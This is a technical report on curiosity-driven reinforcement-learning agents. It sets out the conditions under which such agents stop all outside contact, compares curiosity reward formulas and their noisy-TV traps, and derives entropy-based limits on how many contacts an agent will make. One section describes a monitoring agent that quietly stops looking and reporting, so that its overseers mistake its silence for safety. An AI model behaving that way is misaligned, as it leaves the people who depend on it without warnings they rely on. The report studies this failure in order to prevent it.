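# Curiosity-driven agents that stop all outside contact: why it happens, when, and what prevents it

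## What it means for a curious agent to stop contact

Curiosity-driven agents are computer programs that choose their actions partly or wholly for what those actions will teach them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, have built them since about 1990, mostly to get programs to explore. Exploration tends to decline, though, because a program that gains only by learning has less to gain the more it has learned, and observing usually takes time, energy or effort. At some point, further observation may no longer seem worthwhile, and the program then stops observing anything beyond its immediate surroundings and stops sending anything out. Sometimes this is the right decision because there is nothing left to find, but if the program is wrong about that, it cannot discover its mistake without outside contact.

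### Agents, rewards and curiosity

In reinforcement learning, an agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each time step it senses the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that links what it senses to what it does. As Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's objective is the total reward it expects over the future, usually with later rewards counting for less than early ones. The agent may therefore accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A reward of zero adds nothing to the total.

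Designers normally tie an agent's reward to a task, such as points in a game or distance from a goal. This task reward (mostly called "extrinsic" reward in the literature) works badly when it is rare. A robot rewarded only for leaving a maze will score zero on almost everything it tries at first, so it can't tell a promising wrong turn from a hopeless one. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) reports that agents in such settings mostly fail to learn what the designer wanted. It surveys the use of intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own learning or surprise and can therefore receive long before any task reward. Designers mainly use intrinsic reward by adding it to the task reward, giving each a weight that can be zero. The learning algorithm needs no change, because it works the same way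 wherever the reward comes from.

The idea of building both curiosity and boredom into such a program goes back to *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the design, which has two parts. A world model predicts what the program will sense next, and a controller picks the actions and earns reward whenever the prediction is wrong. Because the world model learns from its errors, the same situation yields less reward on each visit. Eventually the controller gets "bored" with it and moves on to parts of the environment that the model cannot yet predict.

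Schmidhuber himself pointed out a flaw in the design, which is that pure noise is never predictable, so the agent would be rewarded for it forever. He fixed this by rewarding changes in the reliability of the model's predictions instead of the errors. He tested the fix in a simulated two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly regular. The model's error on the regular part fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve. This is evidence about how an agent trained on curiosity explores, but not about whether it would ever quit, since the agent had to act at every step. The paper also mentions no penalty for moving.

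In this report, "belief" means the probabilities in a program's model, not a human state of mind. An agent's prior belief is the set of probabilities it assigns before an observation, and its posterior belief is the set it assigns afterwards. Suppose an agent gives even odds that a corridor is empty, then looks and sees that it is. Its prior was 50 percent and its posterior is close to 100. The distance between the two is a natural measure of how much the agent learned by looking. An agent that already assigned 99.9 percent to "empty" could expect to learn very little. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) lists a 1995 system that rewarded its agent in proportion to this distance.

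### The room and the door

An agent is in a closed room that it has already learned completely. At each step it can stay in, for a reward of zero, or open the door, for an intrinsic reward *r* minus a contact penalty *c*. Contact means any action that brings information in from outside the room or sends a message out. The penalty covers effort, time and any reward the agent gives up by making contact. Since the agent has to choose before it sees what is outside, it opens the door if the *r* it expects is greater than *c*.

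As a hypothetical example, suppose *c* is 1. On the first day the agent knows nothing about the corridor and expects *r* to be 4, so opening the door is worth 3 and staying in is worth 0. After many visits to the same empty corridor, it expects *r* to be only 0.3. Opening the door is now worth −0.7, so the agent stays in.

The *r* in this example has to include everything a look makes possible, not just the first glance, because a dull corridor may lead to an interesting library. An agent that counts only the next step will therefore sometimes stay in when a more far-sighted agent would go out. Schmidhuber leaves this trade-off between early and late intrinsic rewards to the learning algorithm, which must also account for all the costs of a sequence of actions.

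Like this toy example, the research agenda *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) subtracts costs from a curiosity reward. It proposes agents that maximise their learning progress (the recent fall in prediction error) minus separate costs for observing, acting, computing and keeping a memory. The memory cost applies even when the agent does nothing, so staying in the room would be worth slightly less than zero. This doesn't affect the agent's choice if the memory cost is the same outside, since only the difference between the two options matters. One of Csaky's hypotheses is that tight constraints and costs push agents toward better prediction. It explicitly assumes that the agent "cannot stop interacting", which rules out staying in the room. He lists the case in which tighter constraints "merely collapse behavior" as one result that would count against the hypothesis. Such a collapse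 is at least closely related to the withdrawal discussed here.

### Two conditions for an equilibrium

An agent is in a no-contact equilibrium when both of the following hold:

- **Contact does not pay.** On the agent's present beliefs, no available act of contact is worth its cost.
- **Isolation.** While the agent stays in, it receives no evidence that could alter those beliefs.

The relevant beliefs are about what contact would bring. A clock in the room gives the agent new information every second, but if the time of day is unrelated to the corridor, the equilibrium holds.

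If the agent is not isolated, its withdrawal may be only a pause. Suppose it expects an *r* of 0.3 from the corridor and stays in, but then hears a crash through the thin walls. Its model of an empty corridor did not predict the crash, so the expected *r* jumps to, say, 3, and the agent opens the door. The sound is enough to change its estimate, without anyone redesigning the agent or ordering it out.

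Isolation without the other condition is even less stable. An agent newly placed in a soundproof room gets no news but expects 4 from a corridor it has never seen, so it opens the door at the first opportunity.

With both conditions in place, the agent keeps the door shut because it believes the corridor is dull, and with the door shut it sees nothing that could change that belief. The word "equilibrium" seems appropriate because nothing inside the situation pushes the agent out of it. The definition does not require the belief to be true. If someone fills the corridor with books the next morning, the agent still stays in the room. A no-contact equilibrium is a premature stop if the agent reaches it while there is still something worth learning outside. From inside the room, a premature stop looks the same as a justified one.

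Soundproof walls are not enough to keep an agent isolated, because the passage of time can also give it a reason to look outside. This is an inference from how agents work, not a published result about withdrawal. If the agent's model allows for change in the outside world, the agent becomes less certain about the corridor each day it stays in, and a look becomes more informative. The expected *r* can then rise above *c* again without any new observation. Only an agent that believes the outside is static, or changes in ways it could never learn, avoids this.

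The other complication is that the agent may sometimes act at random. In the algorithm of *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, the program takes a random action in a set share of its steps, whatever its controller recommends. Such an agent would occasionally open the door even when its own estimate favored keeping it shut, and it might be surprised by what it saw. Strictly speaking, it never settles into a no-contact equilibrium while the random steps continue, though on most days it would look to an observer as if it had.

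### Saturation, boredom and idleness

An agent can be quiet for several reasons, and the word "boredom" in particular covers more than one of them.

Saturation is the state in which the intrinsic reward expected from every option has fallen to about zero. Schmidhuber's 2010 overview describes an agent that lives among red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box produces white noise, which can't be learned. If the agent is rewarded for improving its predictions, it soon finds the best policy, which is to open the next unopened red box. To extend the example, suppose the red boxes run out. The agent then has nothing left to learn from any box, so it is saturated.

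An agent can saturate without knowing everything. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, observes that babies and scientists lose interest both in predictable things and in things they expect to stay unpredictable despite some effort, and that robots can be designed to do the same. These unpredictable things may include real noise, but they may also include regularities that are too hard for this agent and that a stronger learner in the same environment might still learn.

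Saturation and the end of contact can also occur separately. If using the door carries a large penalty, the agent stops going out long before it is saturated, since an expected *r* of 0.9 does not offset a penalty of 1. If there is no penalty, a saturated agent is indifferent between going out and staying in, so it may wander about learning nothing.

Boredom means low or negative intrinsic reward for what the agent can already predict. The 1991 controller had the low kind. It left familiar situations because they stopped being rewarding and something else offered more reward. If nothing else offers more, low reward doesn't push the agent to leave, but negative reward can. Suppose the agent loses an amount *b* for each step it spends in a perfectly familiar situation. Staying in is then worth −*b*, and the agent opens the door if *r* − *c* > −*b*, or equivalently if *r* + *b* > *c*. A penalty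 of 0.8 would be enough to send out the agent that expected only 0.3. But if the corridor is just as familiar as the room, the penalty applies there too, and going out is worth −*b* − *c*. This is worse than −*b*, so the agent stays in and keeps losing *b* at each step.

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, describe the same choice between inaction and exploration. Their agent has one model that predicts the next state from its action and another that predicts it without the action as input. The agent is rewarded for the second model's progress in catching up with the first. Once the second model has fully caught up, the action adds no information, and the agent could either hold back its responses to save energy or develop new behaviour that produces new outcomes. They pursue the second option, and their boredom-enabled agents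 built better world models than the other curious agents they tested. But since inaction was also an option, and they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about whether boredom makes people restless or listless, it would be a mistake to assume that a bored agent must explore.

An agent is in a no-contact equilibrium, in any interesting sense, only if it could make contact and would do so if it expected enough from it. This excludes agents that are inactive by design. A program that only answers questions when asked has no reward for exploring, so it wouldn't seek contact whatever it could discover outside. An agent whose designer has removed its means of contact is excluded because it can't reach the outside at all.

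### Curiosity as an end and as a means

So far the agent has valued learning for its own sake, but much curiosity is a means to something else. Following psychologists, Aubret and colleagues give the example of two students with the same mathematics homework, one of whom does it because it is interesting and the other for the grade. The two may behave identically for months, but they stop for different reasons.

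An agent that values learning for its own sake stops contact when it no longer expects to learn enough to make further contact worthwhile. An agent that values learning only as a means to complete a task stops when nothing it could learn would improve how it acts on that task. This can happen very early. For example, a delivery robot that only needs to know whether a corridor is clear has no use for the books in it, and may leave an enormous amount unlearned without making any mistake by its own standard. If the robot gets a new task, facts it had ignored may become useful, and it then resumes contact. A purely curious agent has no task, so a change of task can't lead it to resume.

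In his 2006 paper, Schmidhuber notes that some theoretically optimal learning machines can, in principle, find out for themselves whether curiosity is useful in a given environment. He sets this question aside and explicitly assumes from the start that building a world model is good. That is a reasonable choice for studying exploration, but it means the agent's interest in the world depends only on the supply of learnable things.

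Most practical agents combine curiosity with other rewards. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, for example, adds the curiosity reward to the external reward, if there is any. Task reward outside the room can therefore keep the agent using the door long after the curiosity reward has run out. If the agent can complete its task inside the room, it has one less reason to leave. Whether an agent withdraws depends on both rewards and on the weights its designer gave them.

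### A working term, and why the question matters

"No-contact equilibrium" is a working term, and no established field studies the subject under that name. Relevant work is spread across several literatures that seldom refer to one another: reinforcement learning, the theory of idealised universal agents, bandit problems and game theory, the debate over minds that minimise surprise, writing on AI alignment, and recent trials with agents built on language models. Some of this work trains agents on curiosity, but much of it concerns agents with other goals that face a similar choice. Applying those results to curious agents is an argument by analogy, which may fail.

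Early work treated curiosity as a way to prevent idleness. Schmidhuber wrote that a baby that is neither hungry nor thirsty "does not run idle" but conducts experiments. When curiosity no longer keeps an agent active, whoever relies on that agent has a practical problem. If the agent in the room is meant to monitor a building, then once it has withdrawn it will not notice a burst pipe in the corridor or tell anyone that it has stopped looking. People may well take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

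Getting a curious agent to keep reporting is arguably harder than getting it to keep looking outside. Looking can teach it something, but sending a message teaches it nothing unless it gets a reply it could not have predicted. An agent with only intrinsic reward therefore has less reason to report than to look, and if every reply is the same polite acknowledgement, it may stop reporting while still looking outside every day.

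## Choosing a measure of curiosity and knowing how it runs out

The agent in the room opened the door whenever the intrinsic reward *r* it expected outside was greater than the contact cost *c*. How long it keeps doing so depends on how *r* is calculated. The main formulas measure how wrong the agent's predictions are, how rarely it has visited a place, how fast its predictions improve, or how much an observation changes its beliefs. All of these tend to be high in an unfamiliar place, so the choice of formula matters little early on and more once the agent has learned most of what it can.

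Researchers usually want curiosity rewards to run out. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent intrinsic reward may bias the agent away from the best policy for its task, and recommends rewards that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. Such rewards suit an agent that also has a task reward, but not a purely curious agent, which would have no other reward left.

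### Prediction error and the noisy TV

The oldest formula rewards the agent for being wrong. As Bhaskara and Wang (2026) write it in *Curiosity-Critic*, the reward is

*r* = ‖θ(*s*, *a*) − *s′*‖

where *s* is the present state, *a* the action, *s′* the state that follows, and θ(*s*, *a*) the world model's prediction of it. The bars stand for the distance between the two, so a perfect prediction earns nothing. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, start from a close relative, the surprisal −log *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which is larger the less probable the model thought the outcome was.

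In a finite world with fixed rules, a capable model eventually predicts everything and the reward falls to zero. But Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of a random event leaves an expected reward equal to the event's entropy, which is its average surprisal. For example, the best possible model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, so every toss yields one bit of reward, no matter how many came before. Even with a penalty of 0.05 bits for each toss, the agent will go on tossing forever.

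Burda and colleagues tested the "noisy TV" thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching it. Without curiosity, the agent never found the goal, but with a prediction-error bonus it typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after long enough training. These agents had a task reward as a reason to leave the screen, which a purely curious agent would lack.

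Bhaskara and Wang measured the trap in a more recent experiment. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each cell shows the agent 200 black-or-white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern, so the agent can learn it. In the other half, the pixels change at random on every visit. Agents rewarded for prediction error left the learnable half almost entirely within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps. They learned essentially nothing about that half, where their final error averaged 7.11. A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have about the same error, 7.07 (0.5 times the square root of 200).

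Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its subject or a partial view of the world can have the same effect as true randomness, because each leaves errors that further experience does not remove. One attempted remedy is to compute the errors only on features of the world that the agent's actions can affect. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this works until the agent gets a remote control for the TV, because the noise then depends on its actions.

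### Random networks and visit counts

Another way round the noise is to give the agent a prediction problem with a fixed answer. Random network distillation, from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), uses two neural networks. The target network *f* starts with random settings and never changes. The predictor *f̂* learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation *x* the agent makes. The reward is the remaining difference:

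*r* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor gets better at reproducing it for observations like those it has been trained on, so a large difference between their outputs signals something new. The target always gives the same output for the same *x*, so randomness in what follows *x* adds no error.

Burda and colleagues ran agents on this reward alone in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and found 21 in one run. Their game scores rose but did not stay consistently high, because the agents had no incentive to repeat an interaction with an object once it had become routine. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as a serious drawback of the method that the signal eventually disappears, since the predictor can adapt so well that hardly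 anything looks new.

How well the method resists noise depends on the networks' inputs. In the grid world, an agent whose networks received only its location ended with an error of 2.22 on the learnable cells. With pixels as input, the error was 6.84, because every random picture was new to the predictor. Similarly, *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a television showing an infinite series of new images could still trap an agent forever, even if the agent's measure of curiosity is immune to a television that flips between a few preset images.

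Visit counts give the simplest formula of all. If *N* is the number of times the agent has visited a place, the reward is

*r* = β / √*N*

where β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose β is 1, one contact costs 0.05, and the corridor leads nowhere else. The hundredth visit earns 0.1, which is still twice its cost. The four-hundredth earns 1/20, or exactly 0.05, and every later visit earns less than it costs. Contact therefore ends after 400 visits. In general it ends after (β/*c*)² visits, so halving the cost to 0.05/2 quadruples the number to 1,600. Burda and colleagues mention that earlier work also used 1/*N*, and with that formula the same agent would stop after only 20 visits. What the corridor contains plays no part in either calculation.

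The figure of 400 also assumes that nobody rescales the reward during training. In both of their 2018 papers, Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its spread to keep it on a steady scale. If the raw reward shrinks everywhere and the divisor shrinks with it, the agent may keep receiving a sizeable bonus for very slight novelty. A contact penalty subtracted after the division would then take much longer to end contact, while a penalty subtracted before the division would be magnified along with the bonus. This follows from the arithmetic of rescaling, but Burda and colleagues didn't test it because neither paper included a contact penalty.

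Counting also doesn't distinguish a place worth studying from a place full of noise. Count-based agents in the grid world finished with an average error of 5.59, much worse than the 2.35 of agents that moved at random. Counts don't reflect changes in a place either. If someone fills the corridor with books after visit 400, the count is still 400 unless the designer makes old visits fade from it, a remedy covered in its own section below. An agent can also use up the bonus on the way to an unexplored region and never return to that region, a failure known as detachment.

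### Learning progress

An agent that earns reward for improving has no reason to watch noise. If *e* is the prediction error on an observation, the reward for learning progress is

*r* = *e*(before learning from the observation) − *e*(after learning from it)

Schmidhuber's broader version, compression progress, applies the same idea to the agent's whole history. The reward is how many fewer bits the improved model needs than the old one to store everything observed so far. Noise produces no reward because no model can compress it, and familiar patterns produce none because the old model has already compressed them.

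The drawback is that the reward is finite. On a single unchanging observation, the rewards add up to the initial error minus the final one. Suppose each visit to the corridor removes a tenth of the remaining error, which starts at 4. The first visit earns 0.4, the twentieth 0.054 and the twenty-first 0.049. With *c* at 0.05, the agent stops after 20 visits because improvement has become slow, even though about an eighth of the original error remains. A subject that yields no improvement until the agent has mastered something else would look just like noise at first.

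Learning progress is also hard to measure from one observation at a time. In the grid world, agents that used the formula above ended with an error of 2.94, far lower than with prediction error as the reward but higher than with random movement. Bhaskara and Wang replace the "after" term with an estimate from an additional network, the critic, which learns how much error will remain at each place however long the world model trains. The reward becomes the present error minus this estimated noise floor. Agents with the critic ended at 1.86 and spent 70.9 percent of their last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, against 42.6 percent for random movement. This deliberately minimal test shows where a reward leads an agent but not when the agent would quit, because every agent had to move at every step.

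A critic's estimate of the noise floor can be too low or too high, and only the first error corrects itself. If the estimate is too low, the reward stays too high and the agent keeps returning. As Bhaskara and Wang explain, each return gives the critic another example, until the estimate is right. They do not discuss an estimate that is too high. In that case the place looks unlearnable, so the agent stays away and the critic gets no examples from there, though what it learns in similar places may still help. If the agent can also decline to move at all, this error seems to lead directly to a premature stop.

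### Information gain

The last of the main formulas compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation *o*. If *h* stands for each hypothesis the agent considers, the reward is

*r* = Σ *p*(*h* | *o*) log₂ [ *p*(*h* | *o*) / *p*(*h*) ]

where *p*(*h*) is the prior, *p*(*h* | *o*) the posterior and Σ the sum over all hypotheses. An agent that gives even odds to an empty corridor gains exactly one bit by looking. If it is already 99.9 percent sure that the corridor is empty, it would gain almost ten bits by finding someone there, but it considers that so unlikely that the gain it expects is only 0.011 bits. With a cost of 0.05 bits, it stays in.

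Under this formula, the agent gets no reward from noise once it has worked out that it is noise. Each toss of a coin known to be fair carries one bit of surprise but doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the coin. In a fixed world with a finite number of hypotheses, the reward also runs out, because the agent cannot expect to gain more information in total than the uncertainty it began with. The next section uses this limit.

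The agent that looks outside again merely because time has passed also uses information gain. Suppose it has just seen that the corridor is empty, and its model includes a 0.1 percent chance each day that the corridor will switch between empty and occupied. By the sixth day, the expected gain from a look is 0.053 bits, just above the penalty for looking, so the agent opens the door again. Visit counts and estimates of error or progress that depend only on past visits can't prompt the agent to look again in this way, because they change only when it looks.

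### How each measure ends

The table shows what each reward approaches if the agent keeps making contact and can learn what is learnable. The entries for a changing world are inferences from the formulas, because the experiments described so far used worlds with fixed rules.

| Measure | Finite, predictable world | Beside pure noise | World that keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Zero | Stays positive, at the level of the noise | Jumps after each unforeseen change, then falls |
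| Random network distillation | Zero | Falls if the input is the location; can stay high if the input is the noise itself | Returns if the changes look new |
| Visit count | Zero, as β/√*N* | Zero if it counts places; stays at β if every random image counts as new | Keeps falling in places already visited, even if they have changed |
| Learning progress | Zero | Zero on average | Returns after a learnable change, once the agent has met it |
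| Information gain | Zero | Zero, once the agent recognises the noise | Stays positive if the agent's model expects change, and can rise between visits |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep observing a source of noise, because each new observation is unpredictable and so earns a reward. This prevents a no-contact equilibrium, but the agent may learn no more than it would without contact, and someone who measured only how often it made contact would think it was doing well. Rewarding learning progress instead removes the reward for watching noise, and with it the incentive to stay in contact. For an agent meant to keep watching a world that might change, information gain looks like the best of these measures, provided that the designer gives the agent a model in which change is possible. In a world that is finite, fixed and predictable, every measure in the table eventually falls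 to zero, so the choice of formula alone will not keep the agent in contact.

### Boredom as zero reward and boredom as a penalty

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues, despite its emphasis on boredom, gives familiar things zero reward and not a penalty. They compare its two models to a thrower, whose model *P* takes the action into account, and a catcher, *Q*, which has to predict without it. The gap between them is the divergence

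*D* = KL[ *P*(*s′* | *a*, *s*) ‖ *Q*(*s′* | *s*) ]

which measures how much the action still tells the agent about what comes next. As the catcher learns, familiar throws lose their value, and this devaluation is what the algorithm means by boredom. The reward is *D* before an update of the catcher minus *D* after it, so it falls to zero when the catcher stops improving. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded with *D* itself would narrow its behaviour until it repeated a single action.

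Their experiment used a simulated square with one region that pulled the agent in and several that pushed it away. Each agent had 30,000 steps to gather its own data, and its world model then trained on that data for another 30,000 steps. Over 128 runs, the bored agents' models ended with an average error of 1.24 percent, compared with 1.29 percent for the closest rival and 22.1 percent for agents that moved at random. The paper calls the rival "predictive error-driven", but the rival's reward was the fall in prediction error, so it is a learning-progress agent. The bored agents' advantage over it is statistically solid but very small, and both kinds of agent covered about the same share of the square. The simulation had no noise and no penalty for acting, so it gives no evidence on whether a bored agent would withdraw if activity were penalized.

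*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the negative kind of boredom. It trains large language model agents with a penalty for observations that add nothing to what they know about their environment, which discourages them from returning to states they have already seen. On the face of it, this should push a bored agent outward.

Whether a penalty for uninformative observations makes the agent explore depends on what counts as one. If sitting in the familiar room counts, the penalty favours the door, like the loss *b* in the earlier example. But if the agent can avoid the penalty by not observing at all, the penalty discourages looking. Suppose a look is worth 0.3 before a deduction of 0.2 for making it, so its net value is 0.1. If there is a 60 percent chance that the look reveals nothing new, and the penalty for that is 0.5, the expected penalty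 is 0.3 and the net value falls to −0.2. The agent then stays in because of a rule meant to make it explore. These numbers are hypothetical, and agents with a task to finish have other reasons to keep observing, but a designer who adds such a penalty should check what reward the agent gets for doing nothing.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Since 2025, several groups have added curiosity bonuses to the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason, to keep the models from settling too early on a few familiar ways of answering. Much of this work uses mathematics problems, which a model solves without consulting anything outside, so it shows how curiosity rewards behave over long training but not directly how they affect outside contact.

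The most detailed evidence comes from *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested two bonuses on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. One bonus is the spread in predictions from a group of value estimators, each of which predicts how well an answer will turn out. Its average fell steadily over training without any intervention, much as a visit-count bonus would, because the model revisited similar lines of reasoning and the estimators' predictions converged.

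The other bonus rewards answers that the model itself finds improbable:

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σ log π(*o*ₜ | *o*₍<ₜ₎, *q*)

Here *q* is the question, *T* is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and π is the probability the model gave to each token *o*ₜ after the ones before it. A model can keep this bonus high by staying unsure of its own words, which makes it a little like an agent that carries its own noisy television. Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so that it is zero whenever the task reward is zero, and reduced its weight on a schedule. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 48.2 percent both without the bonus and with the bonus at full weight throughout. Reducing the weight linearly gave 48.7 percent, and reducing it along a cosine curve gave 49.7 percent. Keeping the bonus strong early in training and then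 removing it abruptly gave the best result, 50.6 percent. These are modest differences on one small model, but they support the usual view that a curiosity bonus should end once it is no longer useful.

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use visit counts. A language model almost never produces the same text twice, so they estimate the count indirectly. Each time a state occurs, the program draws a fresh set of random values of +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict them. Its best prediction is their average, and the average of *N* such values has an expected square of 1/*N*, so a small output means that the state is familiar. The program adds up the squared outputs along the answer and uses the square root of the total as the bonus, which by construction shrinks as familiar states recur. Zhang and colleagues then keep only a fixed share of the strongest signals within each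 answer, such as the top half. Because this filter is relative, some signals always pass, however weak they have all become.

Counting can also fail because of how the program groups answers. When Dai and colleagues tried a simpler count that sorted answers into cells by similarity, most answers fell into the same few cells or their neighbours. A bonus based on such counts would run out early, and the model would appear to have explored everything because the measure was too coarse to tell its answers apart. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes it as an open question whether counts and prediction errors reliably capture meaningful novelty in a model's reasoning. It also reports that most current methods fix the strength of the bonus in advance, and suggests that adaptive schedules may help.

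Other groups have tried to keep a model's answers varied. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a curiosity reward because answers may become more alike during training, and its training method needs varied answers to compare. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers a bonus that compares each answer only with others in the same batch and is larger for answers that point in an unusual direction in the model's internal representation. Because the bonus does not depend on earlier batches, an answer can earn it even if the model has produced that answer many times before. The bonus therefore does not shrink with experience as a count-based one does, but it stops favouring any answer if all the answers in a batch become the same.

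## Calculating when contact ends

An agent's initial uncertainty limits the information it can expect to gain, so if each contact carries a penalty, only a limited number are worth making. For an ideal Bayesian agent, this limit can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Such an agent assigns a prior probability to each world it might be in, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation.

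### The entropy limit

Entropy measures how unsure the agent is about which world it is in:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*h*) log₂ *p*(*h*)

where *p*(*h*) is the probability of world *h*. If there are 2 equally likely worlds, *H* is 1 bit, and if there are 1,024 it is 10 bits, because ten perfect yes-or-no questions would single one out. An agent that is certain has an entropy of zero, which is the minimum. The limit on contact then follows in four steps.

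1. **One contact.** Before it looks, the agent can work out what it would believe after each possible observation. Weighted by how likely each observation is, these posteriors average out to the prior. It follows that the expected information gain *G* equals the entropy before the contact minus the expected entropy after it.
2. **Many contacts.** The entropy after the first contact is the entropy before the second, and so on. Adding up the gains cancels everything in between: *G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*ₙ = *H* − (expected entropy after *n* contacts).
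3. **The limit.** Entropy can't fall below zero, so the expected gains add up to at most *H*.
4. **The price.** If the agent makes contact only when it expects to gain at least *c*, each contact uses up at least *c* of that total. The agent therefore expects to make at most *H*/*c* contacts.

The identity in step 1 appears in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses the cancellation in step 2 to prove that an agent's exploration dies away, since "there is only a finite amount of information to gain". Neither work penalizes the agent for contact, so step 4 is an inference from their results.

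### Ten bits of uncertainty

A hypothetical agent with 1,024 equally likely worlds has 10 bits of uncertainty. If its contact cost is 0.1 bits, it can expect to make at most 10/0.1 = 100 contacts. The actual number depends on how much it learns from each one. If each contact reliably answers a yes-or-no question that halves the list of possible worlds, the agent gains 1 bit each time and finishes after ten questions.

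Unreliable answers make the agent ask questions for much longer. If an answer is right only 70 percent of the time, even the best question is worth 0.119 bits. An agent that looks one question ahead also stops before it is sure. Once a single world has reached a probability of about 70 percent, no remaining question is worth the 0.1 bits the agent requires, so it stops. By its own estimate, it may then have almost a 30 percent chance of having settled on the wrong world. More questions would probably expose the error, but the agent considers only the next one, which it expects to teach it too little.

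The limit of 100 is an average over everything the agent thinks might happen, so an unlucky run can exceed it. For example, a glimpse of a shadow might bring the agent that was 99.9 percent sure the corridor was empty back to even odds. Its entropy would then rise from 0.011 bits to 1 bit, giving it a reason to look again.

Cohen and colleagues divide this kind of average by the prior probability of the world the agent is actually in, which gives a limit for that world. Here the true world had a prior of 1/1,024, so the average number of contacts in it is at most 102,400. This limit is very loose, but because it is finite, contact eventually ends with probability 1. The calculation doesn't apply if the agent assigned the true world a prior of zero.

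### What the limit depends on

The limit is useful only if *H* is finite. An agent that considers infinitely many worlds can start with infinite entropy, and its total expected gain may then have no limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the total converges if the agent discounts later gains or if its prior has finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues choose a prior with finite entropy. Their agent considers every world a computer program could simulate and favours those with short programs, penalising length slightly more than is usual in this theory to keep the entropy finite.

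The derivation also assumes that the world is fixed. In the corridor that had a 0.1 percent chance each day of switching between empty and occupied, each day adds 0.0114 bits of information to learn. If the agent looks only when it expects to learn at least 0.05 bits, it can look at most once every 4.4 days on average, however long it runs. The agent described earlier, which looked again on the sixth day, was within this limit. A changing world therefore limits how often the agent makes contact, but not the total number of contacts.

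Finally, cost and gain have to be in the same units. Contact usually takes time or energy, so the designer has to decide how much of it a bit is worth. If a look takes two seconds and the designer values a bit at 20 seconds, *c* is 0.1 bits. Valuing a bit at 10 seconds doubles *c* and reduces the limit in the example from 100 contacts to 50. When a curious agent stops therefore depends partly on its designer's choice, even if the agent reasons perfectly.

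### A coin of unknown bias

If the possible worlds differ by a quantity that can take any value in a range, the entropy is infinite from the start. For example, if a coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, specifying it exactly would take infinitely many digits, so *H*/*c* gives no limit on the number of tosses. Contact still ends if each toss carries a penalty, because the agent learns less from each toss than from the one before.

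After *n* tosses, the range of plausible biases has a width proportional to 1/√*n*. Four times as many tosses therefore halve the range, which amounts to one more bit. In nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the total gain grows as ½ ln *n*, and the next toss adds about

*G* ≈ 1/(2*n*) nats

This approximation is standard for large *n*, and the figures below are calculated from it. At a cost of 0.01 nats per toss, the agent stops after about 50 tosses, since 1/(2 × 50) = 0.01. By then it has gained about 1.5 nats, and its estimate of the probability of heads for a roughly fair coin is typically off by 0.07. At a tenth of the cost, it makes about 500 tosses and reduces the error to about 0.02. Halving the cost doubles the number of tosses, whereas it quadrupled the number of visits under the visit-count bonus β/√*N*.

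If tosses carry no penalty, the agent always expects to gain a little from another one, so contact never strictly ends. The total gain has no limit, but it grows slowly. Going from 50 tosses to a million adds only about 5 nats, and by then the next toss is expected to add half a millionth of a nat. Even a tiny penalty the designer overlooked would have stopped the agent long before that.

The coin also shows that *H*/*c* can be far above the real stopping point. Suppose the agent considers only 1,024 evenly spaced biases, so *H* is 10 bits, or 6.93 nats. If *c* is 0.01 nats, the upper limit *H*/*c* is 693 tosses. The agent would still stop after about 50, because it can't yet tell neighbouring biases apart and another toss would hardly help. Predicting when the agent will actually stop requires knowing how quickly its gains shrink.

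### Looking one step ahead or several

So far the agent has compared *c* only with the gain from the next contact, so a dull corridor can keep it from ever reaching the library beyond. For example, if *c* is 0.1 bits per contact, a look down the corridor is worth 0.02 bits, and the library is worth 3 bits, an agent that plans one step ahead stays in the room because 0.02 is less than 0.1. An agent that plans two steps ahead leaves, because the two contacts are worth 3.02 bits in total and 2*c* is only 0.2.

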